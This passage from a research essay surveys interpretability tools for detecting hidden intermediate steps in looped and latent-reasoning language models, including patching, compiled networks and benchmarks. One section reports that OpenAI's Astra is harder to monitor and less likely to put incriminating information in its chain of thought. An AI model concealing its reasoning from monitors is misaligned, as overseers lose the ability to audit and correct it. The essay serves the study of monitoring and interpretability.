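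The results for pretrained looped models are less clear. Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), is a family of language models that normally loop four times. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* reports that Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on GSM8k without written steps rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain came in the second loop. That loop also improved results on tests without arithmetic, so the gain isn't good evidence of step-by-step calculation.

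The same paper looked for an unwritten a + b in problems with a third number, c. It found a small signal that changed as expected when the prompt asked for a − b instead, but this signal could also have been the final answer with c added back. Replacing the signal with one from another problem changed the answer's last digit as predicted in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. The paper leaves open whether the model uses the value.

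Even when a tool finds a value, the loop where it appears can depend on the tool. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied versions of Anthropic's J-lens to Huginn, each designed to translate states into those of a particular later loop. For "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" ranked first at loops 2–3, 7, 10–11 or 14–15, depending on the version. Tokyo is the answer to this prompt, and the known intermediate would be Japan. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* found that, in Ouro, a Jacobian lens fails at the boundaries between loops, although the states can be decoded directly.

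### What is known about Astra

The subject became pressing on September 1, 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth. According to the report, the technique improved the model's performance but leaves less of its thinking visible. Hashim notes that the claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development.

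OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model uses recurrence, and he promised more details of its architecture. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their statement comes closer than Pachocki's reply to confirming that Astra uses recurrence.

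Two days after the report, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The overview does not mention recurrent depth. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than "architecture changes". Pachocki likewise wrote, in a post quoted in Reece's *Astra* (2026), that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting worse for reasons that don't depend on such changes. OpenAI has confirmed the decline but disputes that looping caused it, and outsiders can't test this without access to the model's internals.

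Neither the safety overview nor these news reports describe a tool for reading Astra's hidden steps, and there seems to be no public test of such a tool on problems with known intermediate quantities. A limit on depth doesn't reveal which steps the model takes, but OpenAI could investigate them with questions like Greenblatt's about the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. Researchers would look for 86 after each loop, then replace it with 79 and check whether the answer changed from radon to gold. OpenAI concludes that auditing needs methods beyond the chain of thought.

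### Hidden vectors trained to resemble words

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, offer a way to make hidden reasoning readable. Their models, based on Qwen3, switch between writing text and feeding hidden vectors back in. They don't loop their layers. In hidden mode, a small added network turns the final-layer activation h into the next input:

e = h + W₂ · σ(W₁ · h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. To read a hidden step, the researchers find the token whose input vector is closest in direction to e. This works because supervised training moved each e towards the input vector of a token from a written solution.

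The two measures of interpretability do not test whether the words are correct. The readability score is the average similarity between the hidden vectors and their nearest tokens. The specificity score compares how many words the readout shares with its own question and with other questions from the same task. But a known intermediate is by definition not in the question, so finding it can't raise this score. The score also ignores words of one or two characters. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, a readout would get credit for "crossword" but not for the 30 and 40 that lead to the answer.

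The replacement tests are more informative. The researchers changed the hidden vectors as the models solved problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions:

| Change to the hidden vectors | Accuracy, 8B model | Accuracy, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Replaced with the nearest token's vector | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Replaced with an average hidden vector | 53.6% | 58.4% |
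| Replaced with vectors from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Hidden mode blocked, so the model reasons in text | 80.4% | 78.8% |

Replacing each vector with the token that the tool reads from it lowered the score by only one or two points. This is good evidence that the readout captures most of what the model needs from these vectors. Neither lens has passed a comparable test on Huginn. But the result doesn't show that the tokens are the steps of a correct solution, or that the answer depends on any particular token. Zou and colleagues could test this by replacing a single known intermediate in the readout and checking whether the answer changes to match.

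A model that passed the test could still do some reasoning that the readout doesn't capture. The readout covers only the vectors carried from one step to the next, and the model can compute other intermediates during the full pass through the layers that produces each vector.

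## Networks whose internal algorithm is known

Two lenses found no chain of steps in Huginn, but it was unclear whether they had missed the steps or the model had performed none. A task with known intermediates has a known answer and suggests one way to compute it, but a trained network may compute it differently. Researchers who build the network themselves also know its algorithm, so they can check a tool's findings against it.

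### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The user writes the program in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation on one token at a time becomes an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, and an operation that gathers values from several tokens becomes an attention head.

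Their main example gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program first computes is_x, which is 1 for an "x" and 0 for anything else. It then averages is_x over the current token and all earlier ones:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x (known intermediate) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction (output) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. An MLP writes is_x, and the attention head in the next layer averages it. If a researcher sets is_x to 1 at the "c", the last fraction must change from 1/2 to 3/4.

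As with the sum of two stored digits, a linear probe can recover is_x before the MLP computes it, because the token's identity is among the 12 input numbers. This follows from the program, whereas in an ordinary model researchers would have to infer it from experiments.

Lindner and colleagues suggested using compiled models to test probes and patching, but they mainly used theirs to study compression. When they trained a linear map to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, the model dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in overlapping directions.

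### Training a network to follow a circuit

Compiled networks look unnatural because most of their weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small, more natural transformers trained to follow known circuits, which are the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for the name task, in which a model must finish a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. For example, the right ending for "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" is "Mary".

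To make such a network, they matched each component of the compiled model with a component of a new network and left some of the new components unassigned. Training then pursued three goals:

1. The network gives the right answers.
2. When an assigned component receives its activation from another input, the answer changes as it does in the compiled model after the same swap.
3. When an unassigned component receives its activation from another input, the answer stays the same.

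Researchers call this form of activation patching an interchange intervention. Earlier work had used only the first two goals, and Gupta and colleagues found that in networks trained this way, unassigned components performed part of the computation. They added the third goal and trained the main networks until every swap in the validation data had the intended result.

Tools that search for circuits give each connection in a network an importance score. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a tool ranks a connection in the known circuit above one outside it. On 16 networks, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison using circuits worked out by hand had found little difference between the two. The refined version of a gradient-based approximation to patching did about as well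 as ACDC, while the basic version did poorly.

In 2025, *MIB* used the same training method to build another network for the name task. The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching of every connection scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, although it was the best method on GPT-2 small. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have done poorly because it is slow, and so was run on few examples, and because it tests connections one at a time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark, lists no score on this network for any of the new methods.

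The true circuit is also less certain in these networks than in compiled ones. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the answer. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but the effect could also arise because zeroing can put a network into a state that no input would produce.

### Scoring a proposed location

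Finding a circuit shows which components matter, but not what they store. *MIB* has a separate track for locating a particular quantity, which it calls a causal variable. The track's tasks are multiple-choice questions about colours and school science, two-digit addition, facts about cities, and the name task. It uses ordinary pretrained models, so the algorithm for each task is a hypothesis.

A submission names a place in the model, an invertible map F, and the entries of F(h) that should hold the variable, where h is the activation at that place. The test has four steps:

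1. Run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, and apply F to both activations.
2. Copy the chosen entries from the source into the base.
3. Apply the inverse of F and let the model finish the base prompt.
4. Check whether its answer matches the algorithm's answer when the variable takes its value from the source.

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the right answer is D, while the source question has options Q to T and the right answer is R, the second option. If the chosen entries hold the position, the model should now answer B, the base question's second option. If they hold the finished answer, it should answer R.

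The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer:

| Variable | Learned directions | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option (colours) | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| Carry in addition | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

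The learned directions come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts them by gradient descent until swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. DAS was the best method overall. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features without supervision, gave no better units than individual neurons. For the carry, *MIB* describes the Llama results as only faint signs of success, and on Gemma 2 every method performed at chance.

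DAS has an advantage over the other methods because it constructs its directions for the variable in question. But because it searches for any direction with the desired effect, it may find one that the model doesn't normally use.

### Patches that work through dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, meaning the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third carries x to the output.

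To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher replaces the amount of v in h with the amount in another run's activation, h′:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the disconnected and dormant units equally. Patching along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried the input, but this happens because the patch uses a difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

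Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. It had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

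| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP had almost none. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, which suggests that the patch had activated a dormant direction. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider patches there less prone to this problem. This is somewhat reassuring for the J-lens swaps of "spider" and "ant", which also act on the residual stream.

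Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test would also reject the third hidden unit, which does carry the input. Patching along that unit from 5 into 1 gives 5, but they calculate that patching without the disconnected part of the direction gives only 1.8.

Their figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction passes too, because only one direction can affect the output in a network with a single output. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues say that the network's distinction between real and misleading directions is artificial, since rotating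 the hidden units exchanges their roles.

The reply by Wu and colleagues is stronger on GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. Wu and colleagues would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and their own experiments gave similar figures. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. When the intermediate is known, a test can require the patch to produce the specific new answer, which would have excluded the MLP direction. Patching the whole component first would also have raised doubts about that direction.

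Wu and colleagues also criticise a factual recall experiment that trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might carry only the finished answer, so researchers should test learned directions on new examples.

### Several algorithms in one network

Even if every swap gives the predicted answer, another algorithm may predict the same answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical steps, such as:

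- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

When both inputs are 1, the two main intermediate values are both 1 in the first version and both 0 in the second. To learn what the network computes internally, a researcher needs to tell such versions apart.

The network has two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the units so that every swap had the predicted effect, including matches for both algorithms. When they searched without a candidate algorithm, they found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR on their own. Each part could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

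The evidence does not single out one explanation, a problem called non-identifiability. It was worse in larger networks, with the median number of perfect matches rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts overstate the problem for known intermediates, because they treat the same algorithm in different units as a different explanation. But two algorithms with perfect scores are enough to show that a perfect score does not identify the algorithm. XOR is also an extreme case, with only four possible inputs and so 16 pairs for a swap. The 729 problems of the form (a + b) × c give more than half a million pairs, so there are many more chances for rival algorithms to give different results. But more pairs do not help if the rivals give the same result on every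 swap of the kind tested, as in the one-site patches that Kadu and colleagues analysed.

Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who believes the problem disappears with scale should explain why. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That may be enough for steering a model, but it is not enough to support the claim that the model computed 11, rather than 18 and 15, on the way to 33.

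### Maps that fit any algorithm

The choice of F in the *MIB* test matters as much as the choice of algorithm. DAS uses a linear map, which can only rotate the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if F can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

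- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as strings of text do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's values.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input has its own activation, F can be a lookup table from activations to the intermediates that the algorithm would compute. After the swap, the inverse of F can return an activation that leads to the required answer. For (6 + 5) × 3, one map could give 11 and another could give 18 and 15 from the same network, because the maps do the calculation.

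A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps and scored them on held-out examples. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a version of the name task in which the intermediate is the order of the names. The maps reached 100% on models with random weights. The maps also fit, less accurately, the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In more than 80% of swaps in another experiment, a map made a small untrained network match an algorithm for comparing pairs of vectors.

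Unlike flexible maps, linear maps came close to a perfect match in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model only as the model learned the task. In the vector task, linear maps lost accuracy in the third layer, which seemed to show where the intermediates were easiest to find. Flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so their scores no longer showed this.

The competition results give a milder example. Adding a simple nonlinear function to DAS raised the best score for a city's country in Llama from 64% to 79%. The same change left the score for the carry at 65%, so this method cannot produce a high score for just any variable. That makes its result for countries more credible and is slight further evidence that Llama has no separate carry.

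### When a causal claim keeps its force

Interventions are still useful despite these results, but the conclusions depend on assumptions. The most important assumption is that the model encodes the variable in a simple way, usually linearly, and the researcher should fix this restriction before searching for the encoding. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so. But researchers mostly search with linear tools, which would tend to miss nonlinear encodings.

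Researchers can test a restriction on the map by trying the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the model. If it also finds the 11 there, the map is probably doing the addition. The patched activation should also resemble one that the model produces on ordinary inputs, because otherwise the patch may be using a dormant direction. A swap that passes these checks and changes 33 to 27 on new problems is good evidence that the model uses the sum. It doesn't establish that the model follows the whole intended procedure, and any answer to that question covers only the rival algorithms that the researcher has compared.

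### Built networks and trained ones

The main objection to built networks is that tools may behave differently on trained ones. The networks in *InterpBench* are closer to ordinary models than compiled networks are. Their weights are distributed like those of ordinary models, and removing the components that ACDC rejects affects their accuracy more as it would in an ordinary model. But each network is very small and performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues also found unusually small gradients in them, which could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly.

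Gupta and colleagues defend the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a tool that can't find the circuit in these simple networks will not give faithful results on large language models. This is reasonable only when the built network provides what the tool needs. In the counting network, the output layer reads only the fraction, so the logit lens could never show is_x. That failure would be weak evidence about how the lens performs on a language model, where intermediates and outputs often share a vocabulary. Small gradients could also make a method look worse than it is. A failure should therefore count against a tool unless a specific feature of the network explains it, and researchers can test that explanation by changing the network.

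Passing is weaker evidence, since a tool that finds a variable stored in its own dimension may not find it among thousands of overlapping ones. Built networks are more useful for exposing false positives. With Gupta and colleagues' method, a researcher could train one network to add by carrying and another to combine a rough total with the last digit, as Claude seems to do. A tool that reported a carry in both networks could not show whether Claude uses one.
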